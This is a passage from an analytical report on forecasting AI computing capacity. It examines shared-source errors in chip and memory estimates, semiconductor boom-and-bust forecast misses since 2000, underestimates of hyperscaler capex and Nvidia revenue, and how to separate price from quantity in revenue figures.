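Kim and colleagues correct the current mean by adding a positive multiple of its latest change. If the mean rose from 5.0 million before the inquiries to 5.5 million after them, adding about 0.8 times that rise gives 5.9 million.

This adjustment can make the estimate worse if the analysts' private information isn't really private. If all ten spoke to the same supplier, they share one piece of evidence, and 5.5 million is already the best estimate. The right multiple is also smaller if analysts already exaggerate their private information. A compute forecaster therefore has to find out where the banks' numbers came from before deciding whether their average has moved too little.

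### Tracing chip estimates to their origin

Chip estimates are especially likely to share errors because analysts have so few sources. Analysts at several banks may question the same equipment makers and server assemblers. If one supplier misunderstands TSMC's plans, every bank that calls it can make the same mistake without reading another bank's notes.

Newspapers and websites repeat each other's estimates, which makes the number of sources look larger than it is. A reader who found CoWoS estimates in MoneyDJ, the Economic Daily News, TechPowerUp and TrendForce's news pages might count four sources, but there were at most two, because TechPowerUp and TrendForce's news desk were relaying the first two.

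The calculations in a compute model can also obscure a shared source. Suppose a server assembler tells two banks that a rack costs 10% more than it does. A modeller divides Nvidia's revenue by the first bank's price and gets 9% too few chips. The modeller then converts the chips to wafers and checks the result against the second bank's wafer estimate. If that bank also started from revenue and used the same price, its estimate is also 9% too low, so the two figures match.

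To guard against this, a forecaster should trace each figure to the first document that contains it and note who produced it, when, what it measured and what evidence it was based on. The trail should end at a company statement or a named analyst's own inquiry. If it ends at an unnamed source, the forecaster can't tell whether the figure is new evidence. The forecaster should count figures with the same origin only once, and check whether original estimates share inputs, such as a chip price or capacity figure. Publication dates also help, because an estimate can't have been copied from one that appeared later.

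Epoch AI has "a fair amount of confidence" in its annual estimates of chip components because they match several outside estimates, which it calls independent. Those include figures from JP Morgan, SemiWiki and TrendForce, but the three are not equally independent of Epoch AI's model.

SemiWiki is the least independent source, because Epoch AI's estimate of total CoWoS capacity is partly based on SemiWiki's figures. Both sources put Google's share of CoWoS demand in 2025 at about 13%. Epoch AI calculated its figure by dividing its estimate of Google's wafers by its estimate of total capacity. If SemiWiki used the same capacity for its figure, the match supports Epoch AI's estimate of Google's wafers relative to SemiWiki's, but it is not evidence about total capacity, because an error there would affect both shares equally.

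Epoch AI also compares its memory results with TrendForce's. TrendForce supplied part of the capacity estimate for the end of 2025, but Epoch AI built its estimate of the memory market from suppliers' disclosures and Counterpoint Research's market shares, so this check is less circular. The two agree closely on Nvidia's share of HBM spending in 2025, at 69% and 68%, but less well on AMD's, at 7% and 10%, which matters for anyone modelling AMD alone. Epoch AI also says that Goldman Sachs's estimate of a $36 billion market corroborates Micron's figure of $35 billion. It does so only if Goldman Sachs added up the market itself, and its analysts could have started from Micron's public number.

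JP Morgan's wafer counts are the most useful of these checks because Epoch AI doesn't list the bank as a source for its capacity figures. The close match for Nvidia makes it unlikely that only one forecaster made a large mistake, such as confusing dies with packages, but both could have made the same mistake.

Disagreement can be easier to learn from than agreement. Epoch AI's estimates of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafer shipments were 4% to 13% higher than SemiAnalysis's in every quarter of 2025. Epoch AI suggests that its fixed price per wafer may be too low, which would make every quarter's count too high. If so, the four gaps are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, but they point to an assumption that can be checked.

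The best check on a group of banks' forecasts is an estimate based on a different kind of evidence. For example, Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's computing power once from electrical capacity and once from cloud spending, and the two results differ by only about 6%. Both calculations depend on assumptions about which chips OpenAI uses, but a supplier's mistake about packaging capacity would have little effect on either. Their agreement is therefore stronger evidence than a similar match between two banks that had asked the same suppliers about TSMC.

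## How chip cycles produce large errors at turning points

Chip sales have repeatedly surged and then fallen, and forecasters have tended to miss the same turns. In late 2000 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chipmakers' trade body, expected worldwide sales to grow by more than a fifth in 2001, but they fell by about a third. Forecasters can make this mistake even after questioning many companies, because in a boom every company's orders can exceed the number of chips people will use.

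### How orders outrun demand

Chipmakers plan factories and order machines years ahead, so supply can't follow demand closely. They also see their customers' orders rather than actual chip use, and orders swing more.

Suppose a server maker uses 100,000 chips a month and keeps two months' supply in stock. If its use rises 10%, it has to order 110,000 chips to use and another 20,000 to raise its stock from 200,000 to 220,000, so its order rises 30% to 130,000. If its use later drops back to 100,000, it can run down the extra stock and order only 80,000. Supply-chain researchers call this amplification the bullwhip effect.

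The swing in orders can grow again when chipmakers buy equipment. A chipmaker with 100 machines normally buys ten a year as replacements. If it treats the 30% rise in orders as real demand and expands to match, it needs forty that year.

Shortages give buyers another reason to order more than they need. Suppose a chipmaker can supply 100,000 chips and divides them in proportion to orders, and two buyers need 60,000 each. If both order what they need, each gets 50,000. If one orders 120,000, it gets about 67,000 and its rival gets about 33,000, so the rival orders 120,000 too. The chipmaker now has orders for 240,000 chips from buyers who need 120,000. Once it can make 120,000, both buyers cancel their excess orders and total orders fall by half, even though the buyers' needs haven't changed.

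An analyst who made channel checks during that shortage could get an honest answer from the chipmaker and still forecast twice the real demand. Sales figures wouldn't reveal the mistake straight away, because chips that buyers stockpile count as sold.

### Orders that never became purchases

*An Empirical Analysis of Forecast Sharing in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (Terwiesch, Ren and colleagues, 2005) measured the reliability of "soft orders", a chipmaker's non-binding orders for machines it expects to want. The study followed one of the largest chipmakers and 78 of its equipment suppliers from September 1999 to July 2001. The chipmaker shared soft orders two years or more ahead, but usually placed firm orders only three to six months before delivery.

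Only 53.2% of 3,031 soft orders became firm orders. The chipmaker also kept changing delivery dates, by an average total of 3.8 months per order, counting shifts to both earlier and later dates.

Some cancellations had causes other than deliberate over-ordering. The period included the start of the 2001 slump, and a chipmaker may also need fewer machines because its existing ones work better than expected. But Terwiesch and colleagues found that the chipmaker and its suppliers punished each other. Suppliers that had seen more cancellations delivered later, especially when the equipment industry had more orders than it could ship, and the chipmaker cancelled more orders with suppliers that had delivered late. Terwiesch and colleagues report that last effect as 19 percentage points for each week of lateness, which looks like a misreading of their result. They used a logit model, in which a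 coefficient of 0.19 changes a probability by at most about 5 points per week.

Cohen, Ho and colleagues estimated in *Measuring Imputed Cost in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* that suppliers treated a cancellation as about twice as costly as a delay, and so were slow to start work. That caution protects suppliers from false orders, but it probably also prolongs real shortages.

Analysts who forecast packaging capacity rely on similar information. When MoneyDJ reported that TSMC had given equipment makers its requirements for 2026, it would have been useful to know whether TSMC had committed to buy the machines, because a forecaster should give a firm order more weight than a requirement TSMC could still withdraw. But multiplying TSMC's requirements by 53% would be wrong, since that rate comes from one buyer around the time of a crash.

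### Forecasts and outcomes since 2000

World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), a non-profit body of chip companies, collects the industry's shipment figures and combines its members' expectations into a consensus forecast twice a year. Its forecasters therefore include people who can see chipmakers' order books.

The table compares industry sales forecasts with later figures. The first forecast comes from DQ Week's *SIA forecasts boom in chip market in 2001* (2000). Vision Systems Design's *SIA revises market outlook* (2003) reports the 32% fall that followed but misprints the year as 2000. SemiWiki's *Robust Semiconductor Market in 2024* gives the 2019 outcome, and *Forecast Analysis* (Rajput, Priestley and colleagues, 2024) gives Gartner's figure for 2023. Other forecasts come from IDC's *Worldwide Semiconductor Market Outlook Upgraded to GROWTH from TROUGH* (2023), from a January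 2024 model that Bajarin checked against results in *In 2023-2024 We Weren’t Bullish Enough* (2026), and from Omdia, as reported in *Warning signs for semiconductor market in AI boom* (Flaherty, 2026).

The 2026 outcome is not yet known, so the 2026 rows use the December 2026 WSTS forecast of $1,803 billion, from EconoTimes' *WSTS Sees Global Semiconductor Sales Near $2.6 Trillion in 2027* (2026). These rows show how far expectations have moved rather than a final error.

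| Year | Forecaster and date | Forecast | Later figure | Status | Later figure ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | SIA, late 2000 | $249bn | $139bn | Outcome | 0.56 |
| 2019 | WSTS, November 2018 | $490bn | $412bn | Outcome | 0.84 |
| 2019 | WSTS, February 2019 | $455bn | $412bn | Outcome | 0.91 |
| 2019 | WSTS, June 2019 | $412bn | $412bn | Outcome | 1.00 |
| 2023 | WSTS, August 2022 | $662bn | $527bn | Outcome | 0.80 |
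| 2023 | WSTS, November 2022 | $557bn | $527bn | Outcome | 0.95 |
| 2023 | Gartner, November 2022 | −3.6% | −11.7% | Outcome | 0.92* |
| 2024 | WSTS, November 2023 | $588bn | $631bn | Outcome | 1.07 |
| 2024 | IDC, November 2023 | $633bn | $631bn | Outcome | 1.00 |
| 2024 | Model checked by Bajarin, January 2024 | $645bn | $631bn | Outcome | 0.98 |
| 2025 | Model checked by Bajarin, January 2024 | $718bn | $796bn | Outcome | 1.11 |
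| 2025 | WSTS, spring 2025 | $701bn | $796bn | Outcome | 1.14 |
| 2025 | WSTS, December 2025 | $772bn | $796bn | Outcome | 1.03 |
| 2026 | WSTS, December 2025 | $975bn | $1,803bn | Revision only | 1.85 |
| 2026 | Omdia, January 2026 | +30.7% | +126.6% | Revision only | 1.73* |
| 2026 | WSTS, spring 2026 | $1,510bn | $1,803bn | Revision only | 1.19 |
| 2026 | Gartner, August 2026 | $1,555bn | $1,803bn | Revision only | 1.16 |

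*Calculated from growth rates: (1 + later growth) ÷ (1 + forecast growth).

The 2001 forecasts were far too high even after forecasters had noticed the slowdown. According to *Forecast Folly* (Dignan, 2001), Gartner's Dataquest unit cut its growth forecast from 27.5% in October to between 5% and 10% by January, which was still about 40 points too high. The SIA gave up on its own forecast in early 2001 because of an "inventory overhang", according to Semiconductor Digest's *2000 was a banner year for the semiconductor industry, SIA reports* (2001). By September, monthly chip sales were 44.6% lower than a year earlier.

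Asking more companies would not have helped much. Semiconductor Digest's *SEMI projects manufacturing equipment market growth of 22% in 2001* describes a survey of 72 equipment and materials companies by SEMI, their trade association. The consensus was that equipment sales would grow by 22% in 2001, the same percentage the SIA forecast for chips. The companies all depended on the same customers and the same investment boom.

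The 2019 forecast became accurate only when the year was almost half over. Memory makers had had several years of strong demand and rising prices, but by the end of 2018 there was too much supply, according to I-Connect007's *Worldwide Semiconductor Revenue to Decline by 7.2% in 2019* (2019). IDC, which made that forecast, also blamed excess inventories in several markets, including cloud infrastructure. Large cloud companies had therefore helped cause a chip downturn before the AI boom.

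In August 2022, WSTS still expected the chip market to grow in 2023, but by November it was forecasting a decline. TechHQ's *Semiconductor revenue to contract for the first time in four years* (2022) reports that Gartner saw weakening demand for memory, high inventories and customers pressing for much lower prices. These conditions followed a chip shortage in 2021.

### Memory accounts for the largest errors

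Memory forecasts have missed by more than forecasts of the industry total, in both directions. In November 2022, WSTS forecast $112 billion of memory sales for 2023, and actual sales were about $92 billion, or 0.82 times the forecast. A year later it forecast $130 billion for 2024, and sales reached $166 billion, or 1.28 times the forecast. For the industry total, sales were 0.95 times the forecast in 2023 and 1.07 times in 2024.

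Memory accounts for about 88% of the increase in WSTS's 2026 forecast. In December 2025, WSTS forecast $295 billion of memory sales and $391 billion of sales of logic chips, the category that includes AI processors. Its latest forecast is $1.02 trillion for memory and $464.5 billion for logic, according to 凤凰网's *WSTS预测：2026年全球半导体市场规模达1.8万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report on the forecast. The memory forecast has more than tripled, while the logic forecast has risen by 19%.

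Much of that increase comes from higher prices. In its August 2026 forecast, Gartner cited a stronger-than-expected rise in memory prices, and it expected sales of everything except memory to grow by 21.9% in 2026. A compute forecaster who inferred from the near doubling in the industry forecast that there would be nearly twice as many AI chips would be badly wrong. Even the 19% rise in logic sales could reflect higher prices or a shift toward more expensive products instead of more chips.

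In Bajarin's current model, the number of chips sold rises by only 25% to 30% from 2025 to 2028, while their average selling price rises by nearly 185%. Revenue would then be about 3.6 times as high, mostly because of higher prices. Chip prices have tended to fall quickly once shortages ended.

### Whether the errors are symmetric

A run of consecutive years is a fairer test than a selection of dramatic ones. The consultancy Semiconductor Intelligence compares public forecasts with WSTS results every year. Its published comparisons cover 2017 to 2025, with a few WSTS forecasts filling the gaps.

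Forecasts were too low for most years of strong growth. The initial prize-winning forecast for 2017 was 11%, and the market grew by 21.6%. Most forecasts for 2018 were between 6% and 8%, but the market grew by 13.7%, according to Electronic Specifier's *The semiconductor market decline in 2019* (2019). *Future Horizons wins SI best 2021 forecast award* (2022) reports that most forecasts for 2021 were between 8% and 14%, and that growth was 26.2%. The best forecast for 2025 was 15%, and several others were between 12% and 14%. The market grew by 25.6%, according to Manners's *Semiconductor Intelligence forecasts 30% semi growth this year* (2026).

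Forecasts were too high when growth slowed or reversed. Forecasts of 2022 growth ranged from 9% to 15%, but SemiWiki's *Steep Decline in 1Q 2023* puts actual growth at 3.2%. The 2019 and 2023 forecasts in the table were also too high. Only the 2020 forecast was close, with WSTS expecting 5.4% growth and the market growing by 6.5%.

Forecasters underestimate swings in both directions, predicting something closer to ordinary growth than what happens. Their forecasts for these nine years missed by an average of 9 percentage points, using the middle of each range or, where there is no range, the last WSTS forecast made before the year. Someone who had known the nine-year average growth rate, about 11%, and predicted it every year would have missed by an average of 12 points, so forecasters did know something about the coming year, but not a great deal. The comparison is only approximate because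 the forecasts come from different firms and were made at different times, roughly one to seven months before or after the year began.

The errors are less symmetric in frequency. Growth beat the forecast in six of the nine years, because upswings lasted longer than downturns. On average, growth beat the forecast by about 3 points.

Forecasts for 2024 and 2025 were too low by an average of 10 points, so a forecaster who knew only those years might sensibly add 10 points to the next forecast. The same adjustment would have increased the error from about 15 points to 25 for 2019, and from 9 to 19 for 2022. Another boom year, however extreme, adds no information about how forecasts behave before a downturn, even though the 100-point rise in the WSTS forecast for 2026 since last December makes the adjustment more tempting.

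The two largest misses in the table are also similar in size. The SIA's forecast for 2001 was 1.8 times the outcome, and the latest figure for 2026 is 1.85 times the forecast that WSTS made a year earlier.

A longer record can mislead because the industry changes. Hutcheson (2025), in *The Chip Insider's Strategic Forecast for 2025*, puts average annual growth since 1995 at 6%, with 70 percentage points between the best and worst years. TechInsights' *Forecasting the Unforecastable* gives an average of just over 10% since 2014, with a standard deviation slightly larger than the average. Hutcheson has also argued that better inventory control has made cycles milder since 2010. The 2001 crash is therefore good evidence that a very large forecast error is possible, but weaker evidence of how likely one is now.

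Forecasters can also overreact once they expect a downturn. In August 2022, while WSTS was still predicting growth, Malcolm Penn's firm Future Horizons forecast a 22% fall for 2023. Semiconductor Intelligence later forecast a 14% fall. Sales fell by about 8%. Penn predicted the direction correctly months before most others, but his forecast missed by more than the WSTS forecast did.

### Whether AI has changed the cycle

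In January 2026, Penn again expected a downturn. Flaherty reports that he forecast growth of about 12% for the year and dismissed predictions that sales would pass $1 trillion. He considered a correction inevitable, though he was unsure when it would come, and thought sales could then fall by 8% to 30%. He pointed to heavy spending on factories, weak economies and AI investment far larger than its returns.

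Bajarin, who chairs the research firm Creative Strategies, argued in the same article that AI had changed the industry permanently. So far, Bajarin has been much closer than Penn on 2026. But Penn's broader claim had no date, so one very good year can't refute it. The lack of a date also makes the claim hard to use in a forecast.

Long-term contracts are the best argument that memory, at least, has changed. techsoda (2026), in *Cortex Advisory Research Note*, checked seven predictions from the second half of 2025. Goldman Sachs made the only clear miss. In July 2025, it cut its estimate of the 2026 HBM market by 13% because it expected new supply to push prices down by a double-digit percentage. Instead, memory stayed scarce and suppliers signed fixed-price contracts lasting three to five years. SK Hynix had an operating margin of 72% in the first quarter of 2026.

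Contracts like these could dampen the cycle. A buyer that has committed to a price and quantity has less reason to order the same chips twice, and a supplier can plan a factory around the commitment. Prepayments would dampen it more, because a buyer that cancels loses money. By contrast, the buyer dropped nearly half of the soft orders that Terwiesch and colleagues studied.

However, nobody has seen how the new contracts hold up when chips are plentiful. Terwiesch and colleagues thought the chipmaker they studied could delay its commitments because it had so much bargaining power. In 2026 the shortage gives memory makers that power. If supply catches up, bargaining power will shift back to a few very large customers, who may press for lower prices as memory buyers did in 2022. The predictions techsoda checked also covered less than a year, during a boom, when optimistic forecasts were likely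 to be right.

Demand is also concentrated. In January, Omdia expected the four largest hyperscalers to spend about $500 billion on capex in 2026. It also calculated that its growth forecast would drop from 30.7% to 8% without memory and logic chips. A few companies' decisions could therefore turn the whole market. Borrowing could make the turn sharper, since a buyer that relies on debt may have to cut orders when lenders become nervous, even if its customers still want the computing power.

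Gartner believes AI has fundamentally changed the memory market and expects memory sales to pass $1 trillion in 2027. WSTS has raised its forecast for total chip sales in 2027 from about $1.9 trillion to $2.6 trillion since the spring, according to EconoTimes' *AI Memory Demand Lifts 2026 Global Semiconductor Sales Outlook to $1.8 Trillion* (2026). Hutcheson's firm, TechInsights, is more cautious about the same changes. In its *Can’t forecast?*, he lists HBM and the hyperscalers among the forces that currently make the market "extremely difficult" to forecast.

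There is strong evidence that AI has made this upswing larger and longer than earlier ones, but the evidence that it has removed the downturn is weak, because all of it comes from a period of shortage. However, a downturn in sales would not necessarily mean fewer AI chips. Memory now makes up 57% of expected chip sales, up from 26% in 2024. If memory revenue halved next year because prices fell, and all other chip sales grew by 20%, the industry's revenue would drop by about 20%, while its output of AI processors could still be rising.

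## Why spending and revenue forecasts were too low in the AI boom

Analysts underestimated hyperscalers' capex in both 2024 and 2025, and their early forecasts for 2026 look even further off. Their longer-range forecasts of Nvidia's revenue also look far too low. Companies report their capex and revenue, so anyone can check these forecasts, but the error in a dollar forecast can differ a lot from the error in computing power.

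### Capital spending

At the start of both 2024 and 2025, the consensus forecast implied that hyperscalers' capex would grow by about 20% that year. According to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025), growth exceeded 50% in both years, so spending was at least 1.25 times the forecast.

The consensus forecast for hyperscalers' capital spending in 2026 has risen with almost every round of company results. Barton's *Underestimating the AI Capex Cycle* puts it at about $518 billion, 65% above its level at the start of the year. The note is undated, but the figure fits autumn 2025, which would put the forecast at about $314 billion at the start of that year. Goldman Sachs reports a rise from $465 billion to $527 billion between October and December. Finviz's *AI Overdrive* gives $667 billion after the next round of results, an increase of $127 billion.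 *Analysts see U.S. hyperscalers spending $755 billion on capex in 2026* (Kharkov, 2026) reports a further rise to $755 billion.

By early August the consensus forecast was $794 billion, according to Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026). Later that month, Dow Jones' *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* (2026), which carries an analysis by the financial weekly Barron's, reported $330 billion spent in the first half of the year and $469 billion forecast for the second, a total of $799 billion.

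| Date | Consensus for 2026 | Late-August consensus ÷ this figure |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | About $314bn | 2.54 |
| October 2025 | $465bn | 1.72 |
| December 2025 | $527bn | 1.52 |
| January 2026 | $540bn | 1.48 |
| February 2026 | $667bn | 1.20 |
| By June 2026 | $755bn | 1.06 |
| Early August 2026 | $794bn | 1.01 |
| Late August 2026 | $799bn | 1.00 |

The rows appear to cover the same five companies: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. MarketMinute (2026) lists them for the December figure, and Dow Jones lists them for the last one. The 62% and 83% growth rates published with the $667 billion and $755 billion figures both imply 2025 spending of about $412 billion. The first row is the least certain because Barton doesn't list the companies.

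Mixing in other totals would distort the series. In April 2026, S&P Global (2026) gave a consensus of $622 billion, which was lower than February's $667 billion but implied slightly higher growth, at 64%. S&P Global was therefore probably counting fewer companies or defining capex more narrowly. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a TrendForce total of $957 billion for 2026, which covers nine companies, four of them Chinese.

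Leaving out Oracle gives a similar result. In August 2025 analysts expected the other four companies to spend $402 billion in 2026, according to *A $400 billion bonanza?* (Nguyen and Bary, 2025). *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts those companies' own guidance as of October 2026 at $720 billion to $740 billion, which is about 1.8 times the analysts' forecast.

Forecasts for 2027 have risen even faster. In January 2026, a Goldman Sachs strategist quoted in Fortune (2026) put consensus capex at an average of $500 billion a year for 2025 to 2027. Subtracting about $400 billion for 2025 and $530 billion for 2026 leaves roughly $570 billion for 2027. By September, according to 东方财富网's *高盛料明年超大规模云服务商AI资本支出增长逾50%至1.2万亿美元* (2026), the consensus for 2027 was $1.1 trillion, about 1.9 times the figure implied in January.

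Barron's found that analysts had raised their first forecasts of fiscal 2027 spending by 183% on average for these five companies, compared with an average revision of 33% over the past decade. The forecast for Alphabet rose by 266%, from $82 billion to $301 billion, and the forecast for Microsoft rose by 78%. The 183% average gives each company equal weight. Applying each company's percentage increase to the forecasts that I/O Fund (2026) published in August suggests that total expected spending for the four largest rose by about 150%.

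The 33% means that forecasts for these companies usually rose even before the boom. But Barron's studied companies that are now among the world's largest spenders. Someone choosing five technology companies ten years ago would have picked some that grew less and would probably have seen smaller upward revisions.

### Nvidia's revenue

According to MBI Deep Dives' *Nvidia Climbing the Wall of Worries* (2026), analysts in August 2025 expected Nvidia's revenue for fiscal 2028 (roughly calendar 2027) to be about $310 billion. A year later, a day or so before Nvidia reported its results, they expected $574 billion. The company then forecast growth of about 70%, which implies revenue of about $700 billion. That is 2.26 times the analysts' first forecast and 1.22 times their second.

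Nvidia has since raised its outlook. On 1 December its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, reaffirmed growth of about 75% for fiscal 2028, from a higher base, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang's Return* (2026). Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2 billion and $115.8 billion for the second and third quarters of fiscal 2027, and expects $130 billion in the fourth. If first-quarter revenue was between $57 billion (the figure two quarters earlier) and $96 billion, 75% growth would take fiscal 2028 revenue to between $700 billion and $770 billion.

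These ratios compare forecasts with guidance because fiscal 2028 has not begun, and Nvidia could still miss its target. Kress said in August that supply would remain a bottleneck through at least fiscal 2028, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Expects 70% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth as Supply Limits Persist* (2026), so meeting the target depends partly on whether suppliers can expand.

Analysts forecast the next quarter far more accurately. They expected Nvidia's revenue to be $109 billion for the three months to October 2026, according to *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets* (Oreskovic, 2026), and actual revenue was 6% higher. Nvidia's guidance for the following quarter was 4% above the consensus for that quarter. The guidance implies 12% growth from one quarter to the next, but revenue per week would grow only about 4%, because the following quarter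 includes an extra week (secwatch.observer, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026).

Small quarterly forecast errors can compound into a huge error over two years. If revenue grows 6% more than analysts expect in each of eight quarters, it ends up 59% above their original forecast. A gap of about 11% a quarter would bring it to 2.26 times the forecast. Analysts correct their starting point after every set of results, so their forecast for the next quarter is never far off. But their forecasts for later years can stay much too low if they don't also raise the growth rates they assume.

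### Following company guidance

Analysts seem to have relied heavily on the companies' guidance. In early 2026, guidance from Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, plus Fitzgerald's estimate for Microsoft, came to at least $640 billion. The consensus for those four companies and Oracle then settled at $667 billion. That left at most $27 billion for Oracle, so analysts as a group had added little or nothing to the companies' own figures.

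The guidance itself was too low. By July the four companies' combined guidance had risen to between $720 billion and $745 billion, at most 16% above the January figure. An analyst who repeated the January guidance would have underestimated spending by about that much.

Forecasts missed by more before the companies issued guidance. Amazon announced that it would spend $200 billion in 2026, when the consensus was about $147 billion, according to Futurum Group's *AI Capex 2026*. The credit research firm CreditSights had deliberately forecast more than the consensus for Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, but all three companies issued guidance above its forecasts. CreditSights' *Hyperscaler Capex 2026* (2026) reports that the firm raised its forecast of total spending by five companies from about $620 billion in January to about $750 billion.

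Managers may prefer to reveal spending plans gradually, because investors have often reacted badly to large ones. Amazon's shares fell by 8% to 10% after it announced the $200 billion plan, and Alphabet's fell by 7% the day after it raised its upper limit to $205 billion in July. But managers may also have underestimated demand. The guidance record is consistent with either explanation.

### Expecting growth to return to normal

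Analysts can't anchor on guidance for years that companies have not yet discussed. For those years, they seem to have assumed that such rapid growth would soon fade. In August 2025 they expected the four companies' capex to grow more slowly in 2026, in dollars as well as in percentage terms. They forecast a rise of about $50 billion, after a rise of $81 billion in 2024 and an expected $115 billion in 2025.

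In December 2025 analysts expected annual spending growth to slow from 75% in the third quarter of 2025 to 25% by the end of 2026. Instead, the four companies' spending in the third quarter of 2026 was 84% higher than a year earlier. Even optimists had expected a slowdown. CreditSights' *Hyperscaler Capex 2026 Estimates* (2025) projected that growth would halve from 73% to 36%. Goldman Sachs thought the 2026 consensus of $527 billion could be as much as $200 billion too low, but even that would bring spending to only $727 billion.

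In June 2026, the consensus again had spending growth dropping, from 84% in 2026 to 22% in 2027 (龙, 2026, *AI弹药远远还没耗尽！高盛预计2027年科技巨头资本开支规模达1.4万亿美元*). Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows consensus spending flat at $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion from 2027 to 2030. A compute forecaster who uses these figures for 2030 therefore assumes that the spending boom ends next year.

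Analysts had some reason to assume that growth would slow. Chan and colleagues found that exceptional sales growth usually fades, and that analysts were wrong to expect exceptional earnings growth to last. The table compares the consensus with the opposite assumption, that capex will grow as fast as it did the year before. It uses Vanguard's totals, and the 2026 total of $777 billion is still partly a forecast.

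| Year | Growth in consensus at start of year | Previous year's growth | Growth that followed | Outcome ÷ consensus | Outcome ÷ same-growth rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 20% | −3% | 56% | 1.30 | 1.62 |
| 2025 | 20% | 56% | 73% | 1.44 | 1.10 |
| 2026 | 35%* | 73% | 87% (expected) | 1.38 | 1.08 |

*From Aigazine, a less reliable source, although Finviz's figures imply the same $540 billion total.

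The same-growth rule did much better in 2025 and 2026, but it would have missed the start of the boom by more than the analysts did. It will also be too high when growth slows. For 2027 it gives about $1.45 trillion, above the $1.4 trillion in Goldman Sachs's most optimistic scenario from June. Goldman based that scenario on how much the companies could raise from their own cash flow and investment-grade bonds.

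### Slow revision

Analysts may also respond too slowly to news they already have. Economists call forecasts sticky if they give too much weight to the previous forecast:

new forecast = λ × old forecast + (1 − λ) × best forecast from current information

If λ is zero, the analyst uses all the news at once. If it is 0.5, the analyst moves halfway. Suppose the old forecast is $500 billion and the news justifies $600 billion. With λ at 0.5, the new forecast is $550 billion, and the analyst can expect to revise it upwards again even if nothing else happens. In general:

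expected remaining miss = (λ ÷ (1 − λ)) × latest revision

Forecasts that used all the news would not show this pattern, because their next revision would be as likely to be down as up. In *Sticky Expectations and the Profitability Anomaly* (2019), Bouchaud, Krüger and colleagues found the pattern in analysts' earnings forecasts. They also found that analysts were too pessimistic about the future profits of highly profitable companies, a group that now includes Nvidia.

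Stickiness alone is unlikely to explain the size of the upward revisions for 2026. The consensus rose by $62 billion between October and December 2025, and by another $272 billion by August 2026. If stickiness alone caused the later rise, λ would have to be 0.81, meaning that analysts ignored four-fifths of what they knew. The same calculation for the $127 billion revision in early 2026 gives 0.51. Analysts probably also received a great deal of new information, as companies found more demand and enlarged their plans.

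### Leaving room for a beat

The walk-down leaves final forecasts slightly too low, which could explain much of Nvidia's 6% beat in a single quarter. But it is a poor explanation for the $310 billion forecast for fiscal 2028, made more than two years before the end of that year, because investors won't judge the year's results against such an old forecast.

The incentive to keep forecasts low enough for companies to beat hardly applies to capex, because investors don't usually reward a company for spending more than analysts expected, as the falls in Amazon's and Alphabet's shares showed.

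The assumption that growth would soon return to normal probably contributed most to the errors in forecasts more than a year ahead. Analysts repeated it in successive forecasts, and the resulting errors compound. But the three years of low forecasts all come from one boom, so they are closer to one observation than to three independent ones.

### Analysts who expected a slowdown

Some analysts reported signs that spending was about to weaken. In February 2025, the bank TD Cowen, citing channel checks, reported that Microsoft had cancelled US data-centre leases totalling a couple of hundred megawatts. In March, the bank reported that Microsoft had dropped about 2 gigawatts of projects in the US and Europe over six months, and suggested that the company had more capacity than it expected to need.

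Microsoft went on to spend nearly $35 billion in the quarter that ended in September 2025, according to CIO Dive. By July 2026 its guidance for the calendar year was $175 billion. TD Cowen may well have been right about the leases, but a company can cancel some sites while building others. TD Cowen also reported that Google and Meta had taken over some of the capacity. If so, the cancellations moved computing power from one company to another and changed the total little.

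In *Gen AI: Too Much Spend, Too Little Benefit?* (2024), Jim Covello, Goldman Sachs's head of global equity research, doubted that AI could solve problems valuable enough to justify roughly $1 trillion of investment. He still recommended holding shares in AI infrastructure suppliers, because bubbles can take a long time to burst. Covello did not turn his doubts about returns into a forecast of low spending for 2025, and a reader who did so would have been badly wrong.

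There are new reasons to expect a slowdown, although the four companies' early comments about 2027 point to higher spending. In November 2026 the bank Jefferies put the consensus forecast for their 2027 capex at $1.04 trillion, according to 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026). Its strategist Christopher Wood thought the capex race might peak in 2026 or at least pause. Jefferies pointed to the rising cost of insuring and issuing corporate debt. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' free cash flow, the cash left after capex, fell by 70% in a year to $62 billion. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had negative free cash flow in the third quarter.

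Microsoft lowered its guidance in October from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. The change is small and doesn't indicate weaker demand. But a compute forecast for the end of 2026 should exclude capacity that arrives later, whatever the reason for the delay.

### Separating price from quantity

A compute forecaster can't take the misses in dollars and apply them to chips. Revenue is price times quantity, so the ratios multiply:

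revenue ratio = price ratio × quantity ratio

Suppose a bank forecasts that a chip designer will sell 2.5 million chips at $40,000 each, for revenue of $100 billion. Each chip provides 2.5 H100-equivalents, which makes 6.25 million in total. Revenue turns out to be $150 billion, 1.5 times the forecast. How much extra computing power was sold depends on why revenue was higher than forecast.

| What happened | Price per chip | Chips sold | H100-equivalents | Outcome ÷ forecast, in computing power |
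|---|---|---|---|---|
| More chips at the expected price | $40,000 | 3.75m | 9.4m | 1.50 |
| The same chip cost 25% more | $50,000 | 3.0m | 7.5m | 1.20 |
| Chips cost 25% more and were 40% faster | $50,000 | 3.0m | 10.5m | 1.68 |

In the middle case, $30 billion of the extra $50 billion came from higher prices and bought no extra computing power. Charging $10,000 more for each of the 2.5 million chips already in the forecast adds $25 billion, and the same increase on the additional 0.5 million chips adds $5 billion. The remaining $20 billion is what those additional chips would have brought in at the old price.

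The last case shows why a higher average selling price is not enough to conclude that the compute miss was smaller. If buyers switch to a faster chip, price per chip can rise while price per unit of computing power falls. The general formula is:

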